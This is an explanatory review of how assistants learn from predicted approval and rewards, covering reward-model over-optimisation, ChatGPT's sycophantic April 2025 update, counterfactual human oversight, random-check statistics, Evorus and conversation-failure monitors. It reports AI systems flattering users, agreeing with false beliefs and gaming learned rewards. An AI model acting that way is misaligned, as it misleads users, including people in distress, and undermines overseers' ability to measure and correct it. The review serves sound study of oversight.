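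Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an assistant write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the rest. Optimising for a reward model's score can therefore make an assistant more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an overall average can hide the increase in sycophancy.

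They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the reply, since people who hold a mistaken belief may favour replies that share it. Thumbs-up data come from people rating replies to their own prompts. The idea is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

Prediction errors make matters worse. When a program picks the highest score from many replies, it tends to pick replies whose scores are too high. Gao and colleagues give a simple case, in which the predicted score equals the true value plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the real share of any predicted gain is

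Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, which is still an improvement. Replies get worse when training leads the assistant to produce replies to which the raters' comparisons no longer apply. For example, if longer answers were better in the original comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after the extra words have stopped helping.

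### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in 2022. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained a series of smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

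They tracked how far the assistant had moved with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. With d as its square root, the true gain R followed

R = d(α − βd)

when the assistant generated n replies and kept the one with the highest score, and

R = d(α − β log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. Here α sets the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation removes it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best point loses everything gained. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidate replies, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models both gave better results.

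Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that correcting for length did not solve the problem.

More labels delay the problem, but the benefit shrinks quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the simulated set-up with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the raters, and the models learning from it had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase would raise the peak by only about 40%. The paper's theory also implies that the safe KL divergence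 grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in comparisons.

The formula fitted the peaks closely, and far better than formulas in which gains grow in proportion to M or its square root. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted replies from a fixed assistant instead of training one, and did not test human preferences.

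### The case for learned rewards and the proposed remedies

Despite these problems, developers can hardly avoid using learned rewards. Meta's training used about 1.3 million examples (about 10,000 steps of 128 each), far too many for people to judge while training runs. A reward model also applies the same standard to every reply, whereas raters differ and get tired. It can average out mistakes in its training labels too. When Aouad and colleagues randomised their labels so that a third contradicted the simulated rater's true preference, the gains still grew in much the same way.

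Averaging only removes errors that vary from rater to rater, though. If most raters enjoy flattery, the average of a million ratings will still reflect that preference.

One remedy is to collect fresh labels on the assistant's current replies and retrain the reward model as training goes on. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the true gain, but they did not test this. Fresh labels should help when the reward model is wrong about what raters want, because the raters can reject the strange replies it scores highly. They help much less when the raters themselves prefer bad replies. OpenAI's A/B tests in effect collected fresh judgments from users, and the results favoured the update.

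Developers can also combine several reward models and distrust replies that the models score very differently. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same ratings will probably share any consistent bias in those ratings.

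Limiting the optimisation is simpler. Developers often subtract a penalty for high KL divergence from the reward, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and the true score at any given KL divergence was no better. They warn that the result may depend on their settings. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty and also limited the weight on predicted hearts, and judged that a weight of 0.1 gave a healthy balance.

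Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which reduces the reward for agreeing with a false belief just enough that training cannot make the assistant more sycophantic than it was at the start. Developers need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training may exploit any mistakes the detector makes. They must also identify sycophancy as a problem in advance.

Human testers can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure. They are few and their impressions are subjective, so if they can veto a launch, they will sometimes block a good model. They may also stop looking closely after approving many good versions in a row. However, OpenAI's testers gave the only pre-launch warning mentioned in either of the company's accounts of the April 2025 update.

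### What failed

Users in the A/B tests approved of the model, so there is little evidence that the prediction of approval failed. Failure is still possible, because OpenAI hasn't published the accuracy of its thumbs signal. A more accurate predictor of thumbs-up clicks would probably have strengthened the case for launching the model.

OpenAI made a more serious mistake in choosing what to predict. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records what one person thinks of one reply at that moment. In its first account, OpenAI concedes that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a compliment that pleases a user once may annoy them by the tenth conversation. It is less clear that most users changed their minds. The Times describes those who objected as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. If most users still liked the update, withdrawing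 it was right only because approval was the wrong goal.

Approval is especially misleading when the user is in distress, because someone who is grateful for a chatbot's encouragement is unlikely to press thumbs-down. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, and other versions were in use for most of that spring and summer. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After August 2025 the company analysed a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

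OpenAI's most immediate failure was giving too little weight to the people who disagreed. They warned the company before the launch, and it recognised that their warning conflicted with the test results but followed the results. Its promise to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses this directly, but the commercial pressure to attract users remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less inclined to validate users. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that GPT-5 was not connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

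## Predicting the next step: Ought's dialog markets and Evorus

A reward model grades replies that an assistant has already written, whereas next-action prediction produces the replies. A model can learn to predict the next action from recorded conversations without anyone adding labels. But copying the next turn doesn't teach the model why people said what they did. Researchers have tried to fix this by predicting further ahead and by writing down the thinking between turns.

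### Looking several turns ahead

Models that imitate one turn at a time often give safe replies such as "I don't know" or "OK". *Towards End-to-End Learning for Efficient Dialogue Agent by Modeling Looking-ahead Ability* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent that predicts the next few turns of both speakers before it replies. In one example, a customer wants a table around noon and hears that 11 o'clock is full. The two sides need four turns to agree if the customer asks which other times are free, but only two if the customer proposes 12 o'clock.

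The agent is a neural network whose input is its own goals, the conversation so far and the latest message. From these it predicts K further turns, one after another, and represents each as a vector h. A backward pass lets the later turns influence the earlier ones. The network then computes a weighted average,

r = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_K h_K,

with weights v that add up to 1, and writes its actual reply from r. It does not write several replies and compare them. Likely later turns, such as the restaurant offering 12 o'clock, simply become part of the material for the reply it writes now. With K = 1 the agent is an ordinary imitator. Jiang and colleagues recommend K = 3 for their short conversations.

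During training, the network learns to match the recorded turns and to predict whether the agent achieved its goals by the end of the conversation. Developers need transcripts marked as successes or failures, and they must write the agent's goals as yes-or-no conditions. They don't need to design a reward or find people for the agent to practise on.

Jiang and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks. In the first, the agent learned from 5,808 conversations in which two crowd workers divided a few objects between them. In the second, a customer made a restaurant reservation. The table below compares the full agent with a version that lacked only the look-ahead.

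| Task and conversation partner | Goals achieved without look-ahead | Goals achieved with look-ahead | Turns without | Turns with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing objects, simulator | 79.4% | 85.1% | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Dividing objects, people | 71.0% | 77.4% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Restaurant booking, simulator | 67.4% | 83.6% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Restaurant booking, people | 58.1% | 61.2% | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Look-ahead helped in every row, but on restaurant bookings it gained 16 points with the simulator and only 3 with people. The human tests may also have been very small. Jiang and colleagues write that each person held 100 conversations per task, yet the scores of all four versions they tested with people on the first task equal 21, 22, 23 and 24 successes out of 31. If there were really only 31 conversations, look-ahead produced two more successes.

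The restaurant result also provides little evidence about saved labour. The researchers had no suitable recordings, so they trained the agent to imitate 1,613 conversations generated by a planning program. People had written that program's states, actions and phrases, and it could already do the agent's job.

Li, He and Williams, in *Temporal Supervised Learning for Inferring a Dialog Policy from Example Conversations*, give a better reason for looking ahead than brevity, which is that the most common next action can lead to a situation where the examples give no guidance. They imagine a calendar assistant that has heard a meeting time but may have misheard it. Most experts ask for the date next, and a few confirm the time first. The experts who ask for the date then correct any mistake in many different ways, so they are hard to imitate, while those who confirm the time behave alike afterwards.

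Their method gives each action a reward equal to the share of experts who would take it, minus 1, and adds later rewards, discounted by a factor γ. Suppose 60% of experts would ask for the date and 40% would confirm the time. After asking, 30% of experts would take the most popular next action, and after confirming, 90% would. With γ = 0.5 and only these two steps, asking scores −0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.75 and confirming scores −0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.65, so the assistant should confirm the time even though most experts would ask for the date.

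Li, He and Williams tested the method only in simulation, with 15 hand-written "experts" that agreed with one another in just 22% of turns. The look-ahead policy matched the experts' actions less often than ordinary imitation did, perhaps because it used a simpler model, but it completed significantly more tasks. Accuracy at predicting the next action is therefore a poor substitute for measuring task success.

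### A shared workspace for the thinking between messages

A longer forecast still predicts only what people say. In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, Stuhlmüller (2017) argued that transcripts provide only "remote supervision" when a conversation needs real thought. Between a patient's answer and the next question, a doctor may weigh several diagnoses and look up a drug. The transcript contains only the question, so a model trained on it has to infer all the steps that led to it.

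Andreas Stuhlmüller worked at Ought, an organisation that wanted to use machine learning to help people think. He saw two related problems with dialogue systems. They could not assess the quality of their predicted replies, so they had no principled way to decide when to leave a reply to a person. A person who did step in could usually help only by writing the whole reply.

His answer was to give the system a written workspace, such as an outline of notes, that people can read and edit. A model predicts the next "cognitive action" rather than the next message. An action can add, edit, move or delete a note, or it can be WAIT, which pauses the system until the workspace changes. The program is a short loop that predicts an action from the current workspace and carries it out.

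Suppose Alice asks where to go on holiday in February. At first, the workspace contains only her question. The model adds a note to find out her budget, then a second note asking how much she wants to spend. The second note begins with "@alice", which sends it to her as a message. The model then predicts WAIT. When Alice answers that she has £600 and will not fly, her reply appears under the question and the loop resumes. The model lists some places within a day's train journey and posts a request for fares, which a separate lookup program fills in. A human contributor deletes a ski resort from the list because Alice has mentioned a bad knee. The model then sends Alice another message with two suggestions.

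The workspace has recorded the steps between the two messages Alice has seen. Each step a person takes gives developers a training example that pairs a workspace with a next action. People can also correct one note without taking over the conversation. The notes are the model's entire input, so a correction can change what the system does next, but the notes do not explain why the model chose a particular action.

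Stuhlmüller expected these small actions to be somewhat easier to predict than whole replies, but still very hard. There were plenty of transcripts to learn from, but no recorded workspaces. He also suspected that several people editing a workspace together could hold useful conversations without machine learning. If so, developers could start with a crowd and automate gradually.

The weakest part of the plan is WAIT. A system that waits whenever it cannot act well has to estimate how well it can act, and Stuhlmüller largely set that problem aside. Ought's *Dialog Markets*, an overview of the wider plan, suggests that a program predict the payment its action will earn and act only if it expects to gain. This is a cost threshold like those used to decide when to call a person, and it also fails if the predictions are overconfident.

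Stuhlmüller's article proposes a design but reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of the complete design since. Language-model agents now often draft plans and query databases between messages, which resembles part of this design, but does not show whether people editing shared notes would improve the conversation enough to justify the time they spend reading them.

### Paying for work that nobody has checked

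To give people a reason to edit the notes, Ought planned a market in which users pledge money towards their questions and contributors, both people and programs, earn a share based on how much they helped. But judging how much a small edit helped can cost more than the edit is worth.

Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* starts from a simple lottery. The market evaluates each contribution in depth with probability ε. It pays r/ε if the evaluation finds that the contribution was worth r, and nothing if the contribution is not evaluated. With ε = 5%, a $2 edit has a one in twenty chance of earning $40, which is $2 on average. This gives contributors the right incentives and keeps evaluation costs low, but the standard deviation of the payment is almost $9, and few people would work for such an irregular income.

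Ought therefore proposed to pay the exact value of the contributions it evaluated and a predicted value for the rest. The predictor would be trained on the evaluated contributions and could use the text itself, other people's votes and, above all, the contributor's record. For the evaluations, Ought suggested asking many questions, such as which edits helped most and how much worse off the user would have been without a particular edit.

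Predicted payments have the same problem as predicted approval. If long comments tend to be good and the market pays for length, people will write long, empty comments. Suppose the predictor values such a comment at $1 but it is worth nothing. At ε = 5%, the author still earns 95 cents on average, because evaluators rarely check.

The market can remove this incentive by always paying the predicted value p and adding (r − p)/ε when it evaluates a contribution. The author of the empty comment then receives $1 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses $19 in the other, for an average of zero. If the predictor is good, payments vary less than in the lottery. However, the market has to collect fines, perhaps from a deposit. Ought's article does not propose this correction. It describes the aim as reducing the variance of payments while introducing as little bias as possible.

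### Christiano's counterfactual oversight

Ought traces this way of seeing the problem to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had applied the same idea to supervising powerful AI systems. *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from his AI control blog hosted on Arbital, describes a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The system consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which has a very small probability (0.001% in his example). Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A system that makes ten million decisions would consult somebody about 100 times.

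The person's answer may arrive long after the decision, so these consultations may not prevent a bad action. They test how good the predictor is and give it data to learn from. Christiano argues that their rarity is an advantage, because a reviewer, or a whole group, can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds. He also argues that the rate cannot fall to zero, because the predictor needs some real answers and someone who steps in very rarely will forget how to do the job. One person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day, drawn from thousands of machines.

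Developers usually collect training data before they deploy a system, and the data go out of date. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes labelling a random subset of cases while the system is in use, and choosing them after it has acted. If the system cannot predict which cases people will check, it cannot behave differently in those cases, so they fairly represent the rest. The Cambridge restaurant guide lacked this protection because it chose its own questions, and it missed some failures that random selection would have picked.

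Christiano also wrote about the corresponding training problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The system has to earn a high reward in every episode but observes the reward in only a few, so it must learn to estimate the rest. A similar method worked on simple tasks in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the interactions.

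He does not claim that the method removes the risk. With a good predictor, any remaining failure would also have got past human oversight, but a poor predictor will make mistakes that a person on the spot would have caught. If a capable system has a motive to exclude people, a coin toss does not remove that motive.

### The arithmetic of random checks

Random checks also let people measure a system whose predictor they do not trust. Let y be 1 if a conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed, let p be the predictor's verdict, and let q be the probability that a person checks. For an unchecked conversation, count p. For a checked one, count

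p + (y − p)/q.

The average over the coin toss is (1 − q)p + q[p + (y − p)/q], which equals y. The predictor's error cancels out however large it is, as long as what people check is chosen purely at random and the checks are correct.

Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations and the predictor passes 930 of them. Reviewers check 50 at random, so q = 0.05. They find that the predictor wrongly passed five conversations and wrongly failed one. The differences add up to −5 + 1 = −4, and dividing by 0.05 gives −80. The estimated number of successes is 930 − 80 = 850, or 85%, compared with 93% from the predictor alone.

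This estimate is unbiased but imprecise, with a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way. If the predictor passed 46 of the 50 checked conversations, the reviewers passed 42. Their verdicts alone would give 84%, with a margin of about 10 points, so this predictor barely improves the estimate. If it disagreed with reviewers in 2% of conversations instead of 12%, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. A predictor that guessed at random would make the estimate less precise than the reviewers' verdicts alone.

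The method also corrects only the total number of missed failures. Reviewers who find five in a 5% sample can estimate that there are about 100 among the 1,000 conversations, but they don't know where the other 95 or so are.

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it for machine-learning predictions as prediction-powered inference, which also provides confidence intervals. It suits language-model judges, which can grade every reply cheaply but may share a bias. Saad-Falcon and colleagues published ARES the same year. It tests systems that answer from retrieved documents by combining automatic grades with a few hundred human ones. People still have to check some replies, but a good judge can reduce how many they need to check for a given precision.

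### Failures too rare to sample

It takes many random checks to show that failures are rare. If a fraction x of conversations fail, the chance that n random checks find no failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. This equals 5% when x ≈ 3/n, so after n checks without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 50 checks the bound is 6%, or 60 failures in 1,000 conversations. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks without a failure.

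The bound holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also applies only to the period they sampled, so a new version of the system or a new kind of user requires new checks.

For rare but grave failures, the method's monthly estimates are right on average but too erratic to be useful in any given month. If ten of a service's million monthly conversations lead to serious harm, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including even one of them. The estimate would be zero in most months and would jump to 333 in a month when reviewers found one.

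A random sample can miss even harms that affect many people. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI estimated for possible signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include nobody with those signs about half the time. To find such cases, a company has to search for signs of them, and it can search only for harms that somebody has thought of. If an action cannot be undone, reviewing it afterwards is no substitute for preventing it.

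### Evorus, a crowd that automated some of its own work

*Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) tested gradual automation in conversations with real users, who could message an assistant about anything through Google Hangouts. Each conversation was staffed by one to five workers recruited on Mechanical Turk. They voted on finished replies instead of editing a workspace like Ought's, but the developers had a similar plan to start with people and hand over small tasks as programs became able to do them.

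Workers proposed replies and voted on one another's. An upvote counted as 1 and a downvote as −0.5, and each proposal automatically received its author's upvote. Evorus sent a reply once its total reached 0.4 times the number of workers present, or 2 with five workers. All the other proposals then disappeared, so that nobody would vote for a reply that no longer fit the conversation.

Chatbots proposed replies alongside the workers, and a "vote bot" upvoted the human proposals it predicted the workers would approve.

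Evorus started with four chatbots. One looked for the most similar message in old conversations and reused the reply. A second did the same with transcripts of television interviews. The third was Cleverbot, a public chatbot, and the fourth picked at random from 13 stock lines such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?"

Later, Evorus learned which chatbot to use. It ranked each one by its record of accepted replies multiplied by how closely the user's message resembled messages the chatbot had answered successfully. The record was

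(accepted replies + 24.9) / (user messages + 83),

which starts every newcomer at 30%. If a new chatbot had 10 replies accepted in its first 20 messages, its score would rise only to 34%, so a short lucky run could not carry it to the top. Evorus also called a lower-ranked chatbot at random each time, to keep collecting votes on chatbots it would otherwise have ignored.

### How the vote bot decided

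Huang and colleagues trained the vote bot on 1,682 replies that workers had approved and 674 that they had voted down in Chorus, an earlier assistant run entirely by a crowd. The most predictive features described the past performance of the worker who wrote the reply. Ought expected its payment predictor to rely on past performance too.

In tests, 74% of the replies that the classifier labelled good were good, hardly better than the 71% it would have scored by labelling every reply good. It recognised only 13% of the bad replies, so the researchers never let it vote against a reply.

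They then worked out how confident it should be before voting for a reply. A correct vote saved 600 of the points that Evorus later converted into workers' pay. A mistaken vote cost 889 points on average, because it had an estimated 69% chance of getting a bad reply accepted, which would trigger payments to the people who had written and supported that reply. If the probabilities are well calibrated, voting saves points on average when the chance of being right is above 889/(600 + 889), or about 60%. The researchers estimated that the best threshold was 65%, and they chose 70% to be a little safer.

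At 70%, the classifier's votes in the test data were correct 82% of the time, and it found 75% of the good replies. These figures imply it would also have voted for about 40% of the bad ones. The calculation includes the wages a bad reply costs but not its effect on the user. People provided the remaining protection, because Evorus could not send a reply on an automatic vote without at least one human upvote as well.

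### What changed when Evorus went live

Eighty people held 281 conversations with Evorus between March and September 2017. The first phase used the four chatbots and the vote bot in 113 conversations. The researchers then switched all automation off for about three months and recorded 129 conversations as a control.

| | Crowd only | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies written by chatbots | 0% | 12.4% |
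| Replies written by workers, per conversation | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Human upvotes per reply sent | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Cost per reply sent | $0.211 | $0.142 |

Human upvotes fell by 14% and the cost of a reply by 33%. Workers wrote no fewer replies per conversation, and the chatbots added about two more messages. That figure follows from their 12.4% share; the paper gives 13.58, evidently by mistake. Because conversations were longer, the cost of a whole conversation fell by only about 20%.

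Some of the saving may have had other causes. The control period came after the automated one and had a different mix of users, and Huang and colleagues did not assign conversations to the two periods at random. A 12% share of automatic replies and a 14% drop in votes also seem too small to explain a one-third cut in cost.

In September, the researchers added chatbots for weather and restaurants and turned on automation for a random half of conversations. Chatbots wrote 13% of the replies in that half, but each reply sent needed an average of 1.90 human upvotes, more than in the crowd-only period. Evorus was calling chatbots more often, and the researchers had raised the number of votes an automatic reply needed from one to two. Huang and colleagues treat this phase as an exploration and do not compare its costs, but it shows that adding automatic proposals can create work for the people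 who judge them.

The evidence on quality is limited. For the first phase, crowd workers rated 54 conversations with automatic replies and 46 without on a five-point scale. The automated conversations scored 0.1 higher on satisfaction and on comfort, but 0.3 lower on clarity and almost 0.4 lower on responsiveness. Huang and colleagues conclude that automation did not make conversations worse, although the lower scores on clarity and responsiveness make this uncertain. In the September phase, average user satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in the automated half and 4.0 in the other half, but only four people in the automated half answered.

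The votes were an imperfect guide to usefulness. In the first phase, workers accepted 42% of the stock lines chosen at random, but only 31% of the replies that the retrieval chatbot had matched to the user's message. A stock line such as "Can you provide some more details?" is rarely wrong. Once a reply needed two votes, the retrieval chatbot did better. A system that learns from approval that is easy to get can favour bland replies, much as ChatGPT's training on thumbs-up ratings favoured pleasing ones.

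Bad replies also got past the voters. One user asked about the new iPhone's features. While workers were listing those of the iPhone X, a chatbot sent a message saying there was no iPhone 7. A worker told the user that some automatic replies made no sense.

A worker could apologise because every Evorus conversation had at least one worker present. The system's automation rate was therefore zero, and its savings came from asking less of people who were there anyway. Those workers could also have checked a random sample of replies with little extra work. The first phase produced roughly 1,750 replies, so a 5% sample would have been about 88. Checking those in context, including for factual accuracy, would have given a direct estimate of how many bad replies the vote bot had helped to send.

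## Predicting failure before a conversation ends: AT&T in 2002 and LLM agents in 2026

Evorus kept a worker in every conversation. A service that doesn't must decide whether to bring a person in while the customer is still there. Researchers at AT&T trained a failure predictor to help make this decision, using recordings from an automated telephone line. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, which first appeared in 2002. They knew of no earlier attempt to learn such predictions from a spoken dialogue system's logs. By 2026 the conversations were longer and the models much larger, but developers still had to choose between predicting failure early and waiting until they could be more certain.

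### AT&T's call router

Callers to AT&T's line heard "AT&T, how may I help you?" and answered in their own words. The system had to work out which of 14 tasks they wanted, such as a person-to-person call or credit for a misdialled number, or whether the request needed a human operator. It then asked for the details of that task, such as a card number.

AT&T tried the system on real customers. A human agent monitored every call and was told only to take over if they noticed a problem. The researchers used 4,692 of these calls and counted a call as a failure if the caller hung up, the agent took over, or the system completed a task the caller had not asked for. About 33% of the calls failed.

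These labels are rough. A caller may hang up because a child has started crying, and a cautious human agent will take over calls that a more patient one would leave alone.

The wrong-task calls are the most troubling. One caller wanted to know the size of a bill, but the system took this as a request to charge a call to another number, collected the numbers it needed and thanked the caller. Agents were monitoring all 867 calls that the researchers set aside for testing. They took over 104 and let 108 end with the wrong task. The researchers do not say whether the agents failed to notice the errors or gave the system too much time.

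### What the predictor knew after one exchange and after two

An exchange is one turn by the system and one by the caller. For each exchange, the predictor used measurements the system already logged, including how many seconds the caller spoke, how much confidence the system assigned to each possible task, and how often it had repeated a question. A separate classifier estimated whether the system had interpreted the exchange correctly.

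The researchers fed these measurements to RIPPER, a program that learns an ordered list of if-then rules. One rule predicts failure if the system has probably misunderstood the second exchange, has classified the caller's request as help with dialling a number, and has received an answer lasting at least 3.12 seconds. An engineer can see why such a rule makes sense, because the system often misclassified long answers as dialling requests.

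The table gives the accuracy for several sets of automatic measurements. The last two columns come from one of these versions.

| What the predictor had seen | Accuracy | Failures caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assume every call succeeds) | 67.1% | 0% | No alarms |
| One exchange | 69.2–70.1% | 31.6% | 56.6% |
| Two exchanges | 78.1–80.3% | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| The whole call | 83.4–87.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

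Predictions based on the first exchange were barely more accurate than assuming that every call succeeds. Adding the second exchange raised accuracy by about ten percentage points and made alarms much more reliable. But 23% of the calls lasted only two exchanges, so a warning after the second came too late for those calls.

The predictor was worst at catching wrong-task calls, whose failure leaves no trace in the logs. After two exchanges it caught only 31% of them, compared with 64% of the calls that ended in a hang-up and 59% of those that a human agent took over. Walker and colleagues suspected that it had seen too few wrong-task calls, so they trained a second predictor on equal numbers of successes and wrong-task calls. It caught 79% of the wrong-task calls, and they conclude that these calls are not inherently harder to predict. However, the second predictor also raised a false alarm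 on 39% of successful calls, compared with 6% before, so much of the improvement may have come from raising the alarm more readily.

### Two costs and one misheard answer

Walker and colleagues distinguish two costs. The lost automation cost is what the company pays a human agent to take a call the system could have handled. The system failure cost arises when the system keeps a call and fails, because an irritated customer may take their business elsewhere. These costs correspond to h and f in the threshold h/f, although they treat both errors as equally costly and leave other ratios to future work.

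Whether the predictor saves money depends on the ratio between the cost of a failed call, f, and the cost of an agent's time on a call, h. In the test, after two exchanges, the predictor flagged 176 of the 867 calls, of which 142 were failures, and missed another 143 failures. If agents resolve every call transferred to them, using the predictor costs 176h + 143f, leaving every call to the system costs 285f, and giving every call to an agent costs 867h. The predictor is the cheapest option only if a failure costs between about 1.2 and 4.8 times as much as an agent's time. If a failure cost ten times as much, giving every call to an agent would have been cheaper for AT&T than using these rules unchanged. RIPPER can give one kind of error more weight, so the company could have trained a more cautious version.

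Walker and colleagues reject the simpler approach of transferring a caller as soon as the system misunderstands something, because the system can often recover from a single error. In their example of a successful call, it mishears a phone number, asks for it again and gets it right. The system identified the wrong task in 20% of exchanges, or nearly once per call on average, yet two-thirds of the calls succeeded. Transferring callers at the first mistake would have sent human agents many calls that didn't need their help.

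Misunderstandings still help predict failure when combined with other information. Rules that used only the automatic estimate of whether the system had understood each exchange reached 70.9% accuracy after two exchanges. Adding the other automatic measurements raised accuracy to 79.2%. Replacing the estimate with human labels raised it to 85.7%, so better speech understanding would also have improved the predictions.

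The aim was to run the line "without the need for the oversight of a human customer care agent". But more than a third of the failure labels in the test calls came from human agents taking over, so a company that withdrew its agents would lose those labels.

### Asking a language model at every turn

A developer can now predict failure without collecting thousands of recordings, by asking a large language model to judge the conversation while it is in progress. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) built such a monitor to compare with its own. After every turn, the language model read the conversation so far, along with five successful and five failed examples. It listed the evidence for success and for failure, then estimated the probability that the conversation would eventually fail. The monitor raised an alarm when this probability first reached a threshold.

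On customer-support chats, the best of three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) predicted failure with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. A language model can therefore work well as a live monitor without being trained for the task.

Language-model judges still have weaknesses that matter for a live alarm, including overconfidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that a cheap judge decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a stronger one, but an overconfident judge would pass on too few. Judges are also less reliable on mood than on facts, and a customer's frustration is one of the signs a live monitor most needs to recognise. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), a study of a customer-service agent, automated ratings matched human ones 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on qualities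 such as empathy and frustration.

A judge that reads transcripts of phone calls misses information that AT&T's rules could use. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that long silences, interruptions and overlapping speech are hard to capture in text. These problems can lead callers to repeat themselves or hang up.

Finally, a judge that rereads the conversation after every turn is slow and expensive.

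### Learning from outcomes which turns matter

Baidya and colleagues wanted a small monitor that needed no labels except the final outcome of each conversation. They noticed that most of a failed conversation looks normal. In one of their customer-support chats, a customer cannot find the option to add an item. The agent asks for account details, then asks several times for feedback about the product and recommends another service before solving the problem. Few of the early turns suggest that the chat will fail.

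After each turn, the monitor uses a fixed language model to convert the latest message and up to 20 recent turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The later parts of the monitor all work from these vectors and the time elapsed.

The simple predictor trains on every prefix, or opening portion, of a conversation as a separate example labeled with the final outcome. A failed chat of 53 turns becomes 53 examples of failure, including one that contains only a greeting. This is statistically sound, because the training data also includes greetings from successful chats, so the predictor learns that a greeting is of little use in predicting the outcome. But the training does not identify which turns contained the evidence.

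To find those turns, the researchers used multiple instance learning, a method for cases where only a whole group of items has a label. One network gives each turn k a risk score s between 0 and 1. Another gives it a weight π, and the weights in a conversation add up to 1. The predicted risk for the whole conversation is

r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_T s_T.

Suppose a four-turn chat has risk scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8. The prediction is 0.77, of which the last turn contributes 0.72. If the chat did fail, training raises the prediction, either by increasing the risk scores or by moving weight to the riskiest turn. Over thousands of chats, the kinds of turn that appear mainly in failures get higher risk scores and weights, while greetings do not.

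The weights depend on the whole conversation, so the monitor cannot compute them until the conversation ends. The researchers therefore trained another network to estimate each turn's weight from the conversation up to that point. The monitor multiplies this estimate by the turn's risk score to get the turn's contribution, and keeps the ten largest contributions so far.

A final small network combines the simple predictor's estimate, the ten contributions and the elapsed time into one probability of failure. The estimate and the contributions complement each other because the estimate rises early but is often wrong, while the contributions rise late but are more accurate.

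### A dial between accuracy and earliness

A probability does not settle when to raise the alarm. Baidya and colleagues trained a separate stopping policy, α-STOP, which decides after each turn whether to alert or wait. If it never alerts, this counts as a prediction of success. The operator sets α, which determines how much accuracy matters compared with speed. The policy learns to minimise

α × E + (1 − α) × t/T,

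where E is 1 if the final verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, t is the number of turns it has waited, and T is a fixed length that 90% of the conversations in the dataset do not exceed.

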